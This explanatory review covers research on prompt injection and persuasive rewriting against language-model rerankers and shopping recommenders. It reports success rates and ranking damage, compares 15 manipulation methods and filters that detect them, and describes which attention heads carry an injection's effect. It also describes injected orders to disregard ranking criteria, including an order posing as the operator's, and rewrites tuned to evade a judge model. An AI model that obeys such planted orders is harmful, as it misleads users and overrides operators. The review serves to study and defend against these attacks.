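| Gemma-3 12 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 89% | 92% |
| Gemma-3 27 | 99% | 71% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
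| Llama-3.3 70 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-Large 0.8 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 7% | no valid replies |
| Flan-T5-XL 3 | 4% | 3% | 6% | 5% | no valid replies |

Most of these results agree closely with the original ones. In pairwise and setwise ranking, the two sets of 2019 results differed by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the format and injection. The larger differences were mostly in small models. For example, redefining relevance for Qwen3-8B in pairwise ranking succeeded in 27 percent of the original trials but only 8 percent of the repeated ones. Yin and colleagues could not fully explain such differences, so the exact rates for the smaller Qwen3 models are less reliable than the near-total success on Llama and GPT-4.1-mini.

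The table omits one combination, task replacement in listwise ranking. The original injection contained an error that caused invalid replies. After consulting its authors, Yin and colleagues corrected the injection and measured success rates of 55 percent on Llama-3.3-70B and 40 percent on GPT-4.1-mini. They left this combination out of most later comparisons because the corrected text differed from the text used in the other formats.

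Yin and colleagues also tested injections on four specialised collections, covering biomedical literature, arguments on disputed questions, scientific claims and encyclopedia entries. Success rates were slightly lower than on web-search passages, but the same models tended to be easy to manipulate, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of rates. Injections succeeded most often on the encyclopedia entries, which averaged 50 words, and less often on the arguments, which averaged 292. The researchers suggest that a longer document dilutes the injection. However, length is not the only influence, because success rates were lower on the scientific abstracts, which averaged 214 words, than on the longer arguments.

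### Larger models are often easier to manipulate

Qian and colleagues reported that the more capable models in their tests tended to be more vulnerable, and Yin and colleagues broadly confirmed this. In the Gemma-3 family, the success rate of task replacement in pairwise ranking rose from 16 percent at 1 billion parameters to 99 percent at 27 billion.

Success rates change less regularly with model size in the Qwen3 family. Task replacement in pairwise ranking succeeded almost every time on the two smallest models and slightly less often on the larger ones. When the injection redefined relevance instead, the rate fell from 75 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 3 percent at 1.7 billion, then rose from 8 percent at 8 billion to 98 percent at 14 billion. Gemma-3 also has an exception, since the same injection succeeded less often on the 27-billion-parameter model than on the 12-billion one.

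A plausible reason for the difference between the injections is that they require different abilities. The replacement task is simple enough for a very small model. A new definition of relevance has an effect only if the model applies it while comparing passages, which larger models generally do better. The same ability to follow instructions makes them useful as rerankers. This explanation fits most of the table, but neither research team tested it directly, and it doesn't account for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's 75 percent.

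Models of different sizes also differ in training data and methods, even within a family, so the pattern doesn't show that size itself causes the weakness. In one test in the original paper, the larger model was less vulnerable. Qian and colleagues took ten queries on popular topics, retrieved the top ten Google results for each and added an injection to the page that the model ranked last. They tried 11 wordings of the ranking request. The injection moved the page up by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B, depending on the wording, and by only 0.8 to 2.3 with the much larger Llama-3-70B. The test was tiny, but it used the raw text of real web pages, and the injections had much weaker effects than in the main experiments, where they almost always succeeded.

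Results from other tasks don't support a general rule about size either. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested several sizes of the older Qwen-2.5 family on tasks in which injected text replaced ordinary data. Among the models that did the ordinary task well, attack success rose to 47 percent at 7 billion parameters and then fell to 42.5 percent at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B did the ordinary task equally well, but only 27 percent of attacks on it succeeded. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against AI agents, tested 19 models. Attacks succeeded in 26 percent of runs on GPT-5 but only 8 percent on the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 13 percent on the newer GPT-5.4.

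### Why Flan-T5 resisted

Google's Flan-T5 models were the clear exception. The injections succeeded in 3.2 percent of trials on the smaller model and 3.3 percent on the larger, averaged over both injections, both placements in the passage, and pairwise and setwise ranking. Over the same conditions, the averages were 70 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and 56 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. Yin and colleagues report lower averages for the two Qwen models, 50 and 43 percent, which understate the gap with Flan-T5 because they include listwise trials, in which small models were harder to manipulate.

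Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder interprets each word of the input using the words on both sides, and its decoder then writes the reply. The other models in the table are decoder-only and process text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that reading in both directions reduces the influence of instructions near the end of the input. They also suggest that Flan-T5's early training, in which the model filled gaps in passages of text, may help it detect text that doesn't belong.

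The study did not test either explanation, and the first fits some of its results poorly. If decoder-only models were vulnerable mainly because they favour late instructions, moving the injection to the start of the passage should have made them much less vulnerable. In pairwise ranking, it made little difference to most of them.

Another possibility is that Flan-T5 is worse at following unfamiliar instructions. Both models failed to return a valid list when asked for a listwise ranking, even with no injection in the passages. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between the request and the models' training, and mention that other researchers got similar models to rank listwise with specially written prompts. A model that cannot follow an unfamiliar request from the operator may fail to follow an attacker's for the same reason.

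Resistance to injection is useful in a search system only if the model also ranks passages well. Gemma-3-1B also resisted most injections, but it produced worse rankings than a basic word-matching search. Both Flan-T5 models ranked passages without injections about as well as Llama models with 8 billion parameters. In a separate test, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates only a small part of its network for each token, was no more resistant than the conventional Qwen3-32B. Injections succeeded in 85 percent of trials on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 84 percent on Qwen3-32B.

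Flan-T5 is only one model family, though, and it differed from the other models in both training and design. Earlier research shows that related models can be manipulated. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) attacked monoT5, a reranker built on the same T5 design, by adding words from the model's own prompt to passages. On the 2019 TREC data, one version of monoT5 ranked the altered passages as many as 64 places higher on average in a list of 1,000. The largest version, with 3 billion parameters, ranked them slightly lower after the same kind of change.

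In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) repeatedly inserted the user's query into unrelated passages, a form of keyword stuffing. An encoder-decoder model, monoT5, then ranked the altered passage among the top five of 100 in up to 61 percent of trials. GPT-4o, which graded such passages one at a time, rated none of them highly relevant. *Led to Mislead* (2026) found that a reranker based on a large language model withstood adversarial rewriting better than encoder-based ones. An operator who switched to an encoder-decoder reranker to block injected instructions might therefore make keyword stuffing more effective.

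### From single choices to complete rankings

A high success rate doesn't necessarily mean that users get much worse results. If the model exchanges one irrelevant passage for another, the attack has succeeded but the ranking is no less useful. Yin and colleagues therefore also measured nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant documents fill the top ten places in the right order. The calculation starts from

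DCG@10 = g₁/log₂(2) + g₂/log₂(3) + … + g₁₀/log₂(11)

where gᵢ is the value of the document in place i, based on its relevance grade. The divisor grows down the list, so a good document counts for less in a lower place. Dividing the total by the highest total that any order could achieve gives nDCG@10.

Suppose that kettle passages A, B, C and D have grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each passage's value equals its grade. The order A, B, C, D scores 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 + 0 = 4.76, the maximum, so its nDCG is 1. If an injection moves D, the article about tea, to the top and the others each drop one place, the total falls to 3.32 and nDCG to 0.70.

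For the full test, a word-matching search retrieved 1,000 passages per query and passed the first 100 to the language model, which reranked them setwise in groups of four. The researchers inserted a prompt injection into every candidate passage that human assessors had graded 0. They tested 15 models, excluding GPT-4.1-mini. In its worst condition, Llama-3.3-70B's nDCG@10 fell from 0.729 to 0.074, far below the 0.506 that the word-matching search scored without reranking. Flan-T5's scores barely changed, and rose slightly in some conditions.

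More capable models had larger drops in score, but their clean scores were also higher, so the share of the clean score lost is a fairer comparison. Averaged over both injections and both placements, the loss was 40 percent for Gemma-3-4B, 78 percent for Gemma-3-12B and 76 percent for Gemma-3-27B. In the Qwen3 family, it was about half for the two smallest models, 74 percent at 14 billion parameters and 66 percent at 32 billion. Llama-3.3-70B lost 80 percent. Vulnerability rose with size on this measure too, but in the Gemma-3 and Qwen3 families it levelled off or fell slightly above 12 to 14 billion parameters.

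Where the injection was placed mattered more here than Qian and colleagues had suggested. Injections at the end of a passage lowered nDCG@10 significantly more than injections at the beginning on 14 of the 15 models, and the average difference was 0.11.

These collapses show what could happen if an attacker controlled all the irrelevant candidates. The model can then fill the top ten with injected passages, which brings the score close to zero. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would rarely know which candidates were irrelevant or be able to alter them all. The Tarnbrook firm controls one page and wants to promote it, so the success rates in the table are more informative for its case. But those rates come from groups of two or four passages chosen to differ in relevance, and the experiments involved no live search engine.

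Which collection was most at risk also depended on the measure. Attacks succeeded more often on the encyclopedia entries than on the 2019 web-search passages, but they damaged the web-search rankings considerably more. Similarly, task replacement almost always changed Qwen3-0.6B's pairwise choices, but the model's average loss in nDCG@10 was only about half that of Llama-3.3-70B, partly because its rankings were worse even without an attack.

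### One injected page in a complete search system

In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues, from the same Queensland team, later ran a test more relevant to the owner of a single page. They altered one product description at a time in a collection of Amazon products and rebuilt the search index each time. The search retrieved ten products, a reranker passed the best five to an answering model, and that model recommended three. Qwen3-8B did both the reranking and the answering.

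The test included a fixed injection that redefined relevance. When the researchers guaranteed that the product would be retrieved, the reranker moved it from tenth place to about fourth on average, the best result of the seven attacks they compared. When the product had to be retrieved normally, only 59 percent of the altered descriptions still appeared among the ten retrieved products, about 21 percent reached the answering model, and about 15 percent appeared in the final recommendations. With guaranteed retrieval and no reranker, 44 percent appeared in the final recommendations.

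According to the team, the added instruction dilutes the words that match the query, so the text that works best on the reranker makes the page harder to find. Pfrommer and colleagues' method produced text closer to the subject and did better. About 88 percent of its descriptions were still retrieved, and 40 percent appeared in the recommendations, compared with 57 percent when retrieval was guaranteed. Pfrommer and colleagues' assumption that an injection leaves retrieval unchanged was therefore optimistic, though much less so for their own method than for a fixed instruction.

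These percentages come from one model, one kind of data, and products that started at the bottom of the retrieved list, where a small fall in similarity to the query is enough to remove them. On average across all seven attacks, 80 percent of altered products that started tenth were still retrieved, compared with 89 percent of those that started sixth.

### Evidence from newer models

The language models in the two passage-ranking studies all date from 2025 or earlier, as do the four that *GEO-Bench* uses to rank products. Later rerankers use newer models. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), for example, used GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8 and Gemma-4 as listwise rerankers but tested no attacks. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Qian and Yin experiments on models of this generation, so the closest evidence comes from tasks in which a model grades or judges a document.

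Several of these tests found much greater resistance to injection. In *This is an Excellent Paper* (2026), Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues ran about 40,000 trials in which models graded student essays and research papers, some containing an instruction to award full marks. The instruction raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points on average but had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 and very little on GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro was in between, with increases of more than 10 points in some conditions. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in technical documents. Attacks succeeded about 11 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 56 percent on GPT-4o and more than 80 percent on three older open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

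Newer models from other developers were easier to manipulate. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested injections in scientific papers and found that they raised the review score in 9.5 percent of cases for GPT-5.4, 76 percent for Gemini-3-Flash and 66 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. These results contradict any simple rule that more capable models are easier to manipulate. They are more consistent with differences in how developers train models to treat instructions in documents.

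The grading tests mostly used blunt demands for a high score, which developers can train a model to recognise. *Nudge the Judge* (2026) studied decisions that software applications delegate to a model. Manipulated content reversed about 61 percent of the decisions by GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, even though the attacks had been designed for a different system. Models are also much less likely to follow the injections that page owners have published on the web than those used in these ranking experiments. The near-total success on Llama-3.3-70B is therefore a poor guide to how often a current reranker would obey a request to put one passage first, which is still unknown.

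## Comparing injected instructions with persuasive rewriting

The passage-ranking experiments used plain instructions to the model, without promotional language. The injections that Pfrommer and colleagues published from their product experiments combined an instruction with lavish praise, so we can't tell from their success which part influenced the model. The difference matters because an operator can train a model to ignore instructions in web pages, but not to ignore every page that makes a good case for a product, since the model is meant to weigh such cases.

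### Orders, boasts and facts

An instruction on the Tarnbrook firm's page to list its kettle first would be a prompt injection, but a true figure for limescale would not. A boast, such as a claim that the Tarnbrook is the only sensible kettle for hard water, falls between the two. It gives no instruction, but a model asked for the best kettle may use it as the answer.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) uses a judge model to detect manipulated product descriptions, which can require fine distinctions. The judge's instructions call for a low score when a description plainly mentions one safety certificate and a high score when it piles up endorsements to push a choice.

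The distinction between injected instructions and persuasive rewriting is also unclear in *GEO-Bench*, a benchmark by Ojas Nimase and colleagues that compares 15 ways of raising an item in a model's ranking. For one of these, Pfrommer and colleagues' search method, Nimase's team told the language model that writes the added text to produce natural product copy and give the AI no instructions. For a blender, the resulting "attack" was a sales pitch claiming that the motor beat those of two expensive brands. For the same blender, a method designed to be stealthy produced garbled text that ended in an instruction to promote the product.

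### The fifteen methods

Three of the methods require the ranking model's weights (its learned parameters), so an attacker can use them only on models whose developers publish the weights. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, adapted this approach from jailbreaking. A program can use the weights to estimate how changing each token of an added text would affect the probability that the reply begins with the target product. It then repeatedly makes changes that raise this probability. The resulting text is usually gibberish because the calculation doesn't favour real sentences.

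Kumar and Lakkaraju tested Llama-2 on a list of ten fictitious coffee machines and a shopper's request for an affordable one. The model almost never recommended one $199 machine, but the added text moved it to first place in most responses. When the order of the products in the input varied, text computed for one fixed order improved the machine's rank in only about 40 percent of responses, while text computed with shuffled lists was much more reliable.

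Later researchers tried to make the text less conspicuous. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, rewarded fluent wording and penalised promotional terms. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, presented RAF, a method that builds the text one token at a time, balancing rank against readability.

Two methods don't require access to model weights. One is the search with feedback that produced the boastful text about the blender. In the other, a language model writes a persuasive addition in a single attempt, without any ranking information.

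The remaining ten methods rewrite the whole description in a fixed style without consulting the ranking model. Eight, such as adding quotations or statistics, come from Aggarwal and colleagues' work on generative engine optimization. The other two come from Puerto and colleagues: one combines several styles, and the other puts a summary for AI readers at the top. Researchers call these methods "white-hat", meaning honest, although the rewriting model may invent the quotations and statistics it adds.

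### One test for all of them

Nimase and colleagues collected 729 items, mostly products, in 83 lists of seven to ten. They made each item the target in turn and kept the original text of the others in its list. The ranking model ranked each list in ten shuffled orders, with the same prompt each time, and the team used the target's median rank. They ran the test on four language models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini.

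Their main measure is the normalized rank gain,

(r_before − r_after) / (L − 1)

where r is the target's median rank, with 1 the best, and L is the number of items in the list. If an edit moves the Tarnbrook from seventh to second among eight kettles, the gain is (7 − 2)/(8 − 1), or 0.71. A move from last to first scores 1, and a move from second to first scores 0.14.

Average gains look small partly because every item is used as a target, including those that already rank first. If each of the eight kettles in turn moved to the top, the gains would range from 0 to 1 and average 0.5. An average gain of 0.179 is therefore a little over a third of the maximum average, and equals a rise of about 1.6 places in a list of ten.

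The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B for the most effective methods and the three that use model weights. The last three columns come from detection tests described below.

| Method | Mean gain | Targets moved to first place | Edits the judge flagged | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after the keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with feedback, Llama as writer | 0.179 | 24% | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 |
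| Search with feedback, Qwen as writer | 0.177 | 22% | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| Single persuasive addition | 0.053 | 7% | 15% | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Rewrite: combined styles | 0.125 | 22% | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Rewrite: quotations | 0.105 | 15% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 |
| Rewrite: citations | 0.098 | 12% | 63% | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Rewrite: statistics | 0.090 | 10% | 74% | 0.021 | 0.071 |
| Rewrite: authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 |
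| Rewrite: summary for AI readers | 0.079 | 15% | 18% | 0.075 | 0.048 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 10% | 100% | 0.000 | −0.005 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 6% | 55% | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Kumar and Lakkaraju's method | 0.013 | 0% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.011 |

Search gained more than three times as much as a single attempt by the same writing model, so the feedback was responsible for the larger gain. Its lead over the best rewriting style, 0.054 with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.096, is less certain. The lead is significant on its own, but not after correcting for the 276 pairs of methods compared, since some gaps this large could arise by chance among so many comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini the two methods were effectively tied, and on Mistral-7B the rewriting style gained more, 0.279 against 0.187.

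Rewriting a page in a persuasive style was enough to change these models' rankings considerably, so a firm that does this without testing the page on any ranking model may get most of the benefit of searching for wording that ranks well. It is unknown how much more an injected instruction would have added, because none of the 15 methods consisted of a plain, readable instruction.

The methods that used the model's weights gained the least, although they had the most access. Nimase and colleagues ran them on Llama-3.1-8B's own weights, but each method computed its text for a different ranking prompt from the one in the test, as an outside attacker would have to. The search had an advantage because it received its feedback under the test prompt. An attacker with both the weights and the prompt might do much better, but the team did not test that case. The figure for Kumar and Lakkaraju's method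 is also weak evidence, since its software produced usable text for only 30 targets.

Xing and colleagues report similar results. RAF text computed on Llama-3.1-8B gave cameras an average rank of 3.37 out of ten on that model. On GPT-5.1, a much larger model whose weights OpenAI has not released, the same text gave them an average rank of 5.76, slightly worse than the 5.5 a product would average with no edit. Xing and colleagues describe reliable attacks on such models as an open problem. They also found that RAF text for different products sometimes converged on the same stock phrases, such as a mention of a stainless steel body. The requirement to sound natural had made the text resemble ordinary advertising copy.

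### The same text, two very different scores

Each new method based on model weights did best in its own authors' tests. Tang, Fan and colleagues reported that StealthRank brought products in Kumar and Lakkaraju's lists to an average rank of 1.46 on Llama-3.1-8B. When Xing and colleagues tested StealthRank with the same model and similar lists, its average rank was between 5.20 and 7.34, depending on the product category, and their own method, RAF, did better.

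*GEO-Bench* isolates the effect of the test. Nimase's team took the texts produced by StealthRank's published software and scored them twice on the same model. The average gain was 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared test. On Kumar and Lakkaraju's lists, it fell from 0.43 to 0.03. Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University co-wrote all three papers, so rivalry between laboratories does not explain the lower score.

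StealthRank's script wrapped the input in a format meant for an older Llama model, and it laid out the products and worded the shopper's request differently from the shared test. The shared test also used the median of ten product orders. The team did not vary these one at a time, so the cause of the drop is unknown. The drop is large enough that a gain measured with one script is a poor predictor of a gain measured with another.

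This is one reason not to compare the gains in *GEO-Bench* directly with the 58 to 96 percent in the 2024 product experiments. The two measures also divide the number of places gained by different numbers. In the imaginary move from seventh to second, the Tarnbrook gains five of the six places available to it, which would be 83 percent on the 2024 measure and 0.71 on the *GEO-Bench* measure. A kettle that rises from second to first scores 100 percent on the older measure and 0.14 on the newer one. The 2024 study promoted only the lowest-ranked product in each category, while *GEO-Bench* promotes every item in turn. Pfrommer and colleagues also allowed instructions in the text their search produced, while Nimase's team did not.

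### What three filters catch

Nimase and colleagues tested three filters that a shop or search service could use to screen descriptions before its model ranks them. The first looked for promotional terms such as "best" or "top choice" and flagged 6 percent of the untouched descriptions. The second used Qwen2.5-14B to rate how likely a description was to contain text meant to influence a ranking system, with the threshold set so that it also flagged 6 percent of untouched descriptions. The third measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly.

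Measuring perplexity, or how hard a text is to predict, exposed only the texts computed from model weights. These made descriptions 1.6 to 9 times as hard to predict as the originals. The persuasive edits in the table made descriptions easier to predict, as fluent text from a language model tends to be, so they would pass a perplexity filter.

The judge flagged about three quarters of the rewrites that added quotations or statistics, but only 10 percent of the rewrites in an authoritative tone, barely more than its rate for untouched text. It flagged 60 percent of the search's additions when Llama wrote them and 22 percent when Qwen did. The judge was the same Qwen model, so it may be less likely to flag text in its own style, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

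The keyword filter missed different kinds of rewrites. It flagged 74 percent of the combined-style rewrites, which removed nearly all their gain, but only 19 percent of those that added statistics. With both filters in use and false alarms at 10 percent, no rewriting style gained more than 0.046, but search with Qwen as the writer still gained 0.081.

False alarms would be a serious burden in a large catalogue. Suppose that 100 of a shop's 10,000 descriptions contain text from the Llama search. The judge would catch about 60 of them but also flag about 594 untouched descriptions, so only one flagged description in 11 would be manipulated. The false-alarm rate also varies with the kind of text. A threshold that the team set to give a 5 percent rate on four of their collections flagged 43 percent of the untouched descriptions in the fifth. No attacker tried to fool the judge, so the detection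 rates may be too high.

### Newer models that look for manipulation

Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *E-GEO*, tested newer models than those in *GEO-Bench*: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. They adapted 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and paired each with ten Amazon listings. For 2,000 of the requests, a language model rewrote one randomly chosen listing without seeing the request. The ranking models had instructions to rank manipulative or unrealistic listings lower and to name any questionable ones.

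Honest rewriting had modest effects. When the team simply asked GPT-5 to improve a listing's chances, the listing rose by 0.13 to 0.87 places, depending on the ranking model. The same request to GPT-4o-mini lowered listings on all five ranking models. Nimase's and Puerto's teams both used GPT-4o-mini for their rewrites, so a model that writes better might have achieved more. GPT-5's gains did not come from adding text, since it shortened listings by about 14 words on average.

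Rewriting listings in an advertising style backfired, lowering them by 2.0 places on GPT-5 and 2.3 on Claude. An authoritative tone lowered them by 1.4 places on GPT-5, although it had helped in *GEO-Bench*. The two versions of that style differed, as *E-GEO*'s encouraged guarantees, whereas Nimase's team had removed a similar request. The *GEO-Bench* prompt also contained no warning about manipulation.

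Bagga and colleagues then tried 14 kinds of manipulative rewrite on 200 requests. The table gives the average change in position for seven of them and, in brackets, the share of rewritten listings that the ranking model flagged as questionable.

| Kind of rewrite | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to rank the product first | −3.9 (100%) | −3.9 (100%) | −3.3 (100%) | −0.3 (94%) | +0.4 (77%) |
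| Hidden order posing as the operator's | −3.8 (100%) | −3.9 (100%) | −3.7 (100%) | +2.5 (77%) | +3.4 (21%) |
| Extreme superlatives | −4.1 (100%) | −4.2 (100%) | −3.9 (100%) | −2.8 (100%) | −2.3 (100%) |
| Invented statistics | −3.3 (98%) | −1.6 (100%) | −2.2 (97%) | +1.7 (63%) | +1.8 (60%) |
| Fake awards | −3.7 (100%) | −2.1 (100%) | −1.9 (95%) | +0.7 (72%) | +0.9 (68%) |
| Hints that rivals are inferior | +0.3 (25%) | −1.5 (89%) | −0.5 (75%) | +0.1 (53%) | +1.5 (34%) |
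| Imitation of a style that models prefer | +0.4 (10%) | +0.5 (18%) | +0.7 (3%) | +1.0 (11%) | +1.0 (15%) |

This is the closest evidence here to a direct comparison of orders and persuasion, and the results differ by model. On GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, orders hurt the listings that used them, and the only method that helped on all three was quietly imitating a preferred style. On DeepSeek and Llama, a hidden order helped more than any form of persuasion. DeepSeek promoted listings with hidden orders even though it flagged most of them as questionable, so detecting manipulation did not always stop it from working.

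These results do not show how the models would behave without the warning in their instructions. Each rewrite also changed the whole listing, so the effect of an injected instruction is mixed with the effect of the new text around it. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) tested a hidden instruction and persuasive edits separately and together, and reports that injected text can suppress a brand in safety-trained models' recommendations. In its tests, a sensational title made no significant difference on either model.

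Bagga's team also had a language model repeatedly revise four of the rewriting instructions to help listings rank high without being caught. The revised instructions increasingly asked for neutral, factual prose. Listings rewritten with the instruction that originally called for extreme superlatives went from losing 4.1 places on GPT-5 to gaining 0.5, and the share that GPT-5 flagged as questionable fell from 100 to 7 percent. The team conclude that, with the warning in place, gains come from better content, not manipulation.

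That conclusion goes a little too far, because a neutral tone does not make a claim true, and a ranking model that reads only the listings can't check how much limescale collects in a kettle. Volunteers compared 100 rewrites with the original listings and scored them 91 out of 100 for faithfulness, but those rewrites came from an instruction that the team had optimized for honest use, not from the attempts to evade detection.

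### When competitors rewrite too

In the results so far, only one page was edited, and it gained over the unedited pages it competed with. Puerto and colleagues tested what happens when more page owners use the same technique, with honest edits and lists of up to ten documents.

Even when only one source used a rewriting technique, it gained little. On GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of technique and subject area produced a significant improvement, and none did on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best technique, a summary for AI readers, raised 26 percent of retail products, lowered 13 percent and left 61 percent where they were. *GEO-Bench* measured larger gains on GPT-4o-mini for some of the same styles, including about 0.7 places in a list of ten for the combined style. The gains in Puerto and colleagues' tests were 0.18 places or less. This difference is another reason not to compare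 numbers from different tests.

The average gain then shrank steadily as more documents used the technique, and was close to zero once all of them did, because one page can rise only if another falls. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that tests with a single editor cannot predict the effect of widespread use. It recommends repeating the tests with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the documents edited.

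Manipulative edits can leave page owners worse off than when they started. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which competing page owners who attacked each other faced a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking but all end up worse off than if none had. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) reports repeated simulations in which rewrites competing for citations adapted to conventional defences. As the rewrites adapted, the documents got worse and picked up unsupported claims.

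## What changes inside the model when an injected source is chosen

Altering a page and recording the answer can show that an injection works, but not how the added words change the model's choice. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also change a single step of its calculation and see whether the answer changes. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B. In each model, much of an injection's effect passed through one or two small components.

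### Attention heads and activation patching

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. Information passes from one token to another through components called attention heads. Llama-3 8B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of its 32 layers. A head calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens to the current one. Researchers say it "attends" to the tokens with large weights. The model computes the next word of its reply from the numbers at the last token, so what a head copies there can directly affect the answer.

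Activation patching tests whether a particular attention head affects the model's choice. Suppose a model picks a magazine's page as the best source on kettles, but picks Tarnbrook's page once that page carries an injection. Researchers run the model on the clean version of the page and save one head's output. They then run it on the injected version, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If the magazine's page regains much of its probability, that head carried part of the injection's effect. Repeating this for every head shows where the effect is concentrated.

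### One query, four pages and a one-letter answer

The source-selection task used 998 queries and their retrieved web pages from the collection that Aggarwal and colleagues built in 2023. Each prompt contained a query and four pages, labelled A to D, and the model had to reply with the letter of the best source. In the injected version, one page ended with an instruction to the search assistant to disregard the ranking criteria and the other pages, along with a claim that this page was the most authoritative and complete. The injections of Pfrommer and colleagues also combined an order with praise. In both cases, the effect of the order can't be separated from the effect of the praise.

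This time the system message included a warning that the pages were untrusted and an instruction never to follow requests in them about ranking, selection or output. The injection still changed the choice for 59 percent of queries on Llama, 43 percent on OLMo and 31 percent on both Gemma and Qwen.

Sun and colleagues report that, on a held-out 15 percent of the queries, Llama chose the injected page 84 percent of the time, Gemma and Qwen 52 percent, and OLMo 47 percent. The models would have chosen some of those pages without an injection. If they would have done so for about a quarter of the queries, as expected by chance with four candidates, the injection added roughly 59 percentage points for Llama and 22 for OLMo. By the same estimate, about half of OLMo's changed choices went to a page other than the injected one.

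For the patching experiments, the team kept only queries where the model's choice had changed and its preference was clear both before and after. This left 528 queries for Llama, 305 for Qwen, 300 for Gemma and 231 for OLMo. The results therefore describe how a choice changes, but provide little evidence about the many cases in which it stayed the same.

The team did more of their tests on a second task, which involved no web pages. The models answered multiple-choice factual questions after the user had argued for a wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. On questions that a model answered correctly without such an argument, it gave a wrong answer in 34 to 63 percent of the trials that included one.

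### A few heads copy the candidate they attend to

On source selection, restoring the clean output of head 24 in Llama's layer 17 raised the probability of the original choice by 32 points on average, compared with 12 points for the next most influential head. Head 24 also had the largest effect on factual questions.

The other models match this pattern less closely. In Gemma, a head in the layer before the one the team singled out had a somewhat larger effect on source selection, 33 points against 28. In Qwen, the effect depended on two heads in the same layer. Restoring either one alone gained 10 to 14 points, but restoring both gained 48, far more than the sum. Patching one head at a time can therefore understate how much a group of heads matters.

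The outputs of these heads fall into four clusters, one for each answer option. When an injection or argument succeeded, the output moved from one cluster to another. The team call this a sharp jump, but they had filtered out cases in which the model was nearly undecided, which may make the change look cleaner than it usually is.

A head's output could change because the head attends to different tokens or because the tokens carry different information. To separate these possibilities, the team restored only the clean attention weights and left the information at each token as it was in the altered run. On factual questions, this recovered 42.1 percentage points of correct-answer probability for Llama's main head, compared with 47.3 for restoring its whole output. The table shows the average gains, in percentage points, for the heads the team singled out.

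| Model | Factual questions, whole output | Factual questions, attention only | Source selection, whole output | Source selection, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47 | 42 | 32 | 32 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 66 | 57 | 28 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 36 | 27 | 21 | 21 |
| Qwen3 4B, head 29 | 28 | 20 | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen3 4B, head 31 | 36 | 28 | 10 | 10 |

On source selection, nearly all of each head's effect comes from the change in its attention, except in Gemma. The head copies whichever candidate it attends to, so an injection can change the answer by shifting the head's attention from the magazine's page to the Tarnbrook's.

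### The signal that directs attention

The team approximated the attention score of candidate j as a product of three numbers,

scoreⱼ ≈ c × q × kⱼ

where c is fixed by the model's weights, q comes from the last token of the prompt, and kⱼ comes from a token in candidate j's entry in the list of answers. Since c and q are positive and the same for every candidate, the candidate with the largest k receives the most attention. The heads mostly attend to the end of each entry, not to its letter. The formula is a simplification. On source selection, the three tokens with the highest approximate scores matched the true top three 64 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the head.

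To test whether k controls the choice, the researchers removed this signal from every token and then added it strongly to a single candidate. They did this for each of the four candidates in turn, so the model would have chosen the boosted candidate 25 percent of the time if the change had no effect. On source selection, the four models chose it in 61 to 72 percent of trials. Similar changes in random directions left the rate at about 25 percent. The added signal was eight times the standard deviation of k in ordinary prompts, so the test shows that k can determine the choice, but not that an injection changes k by that much.

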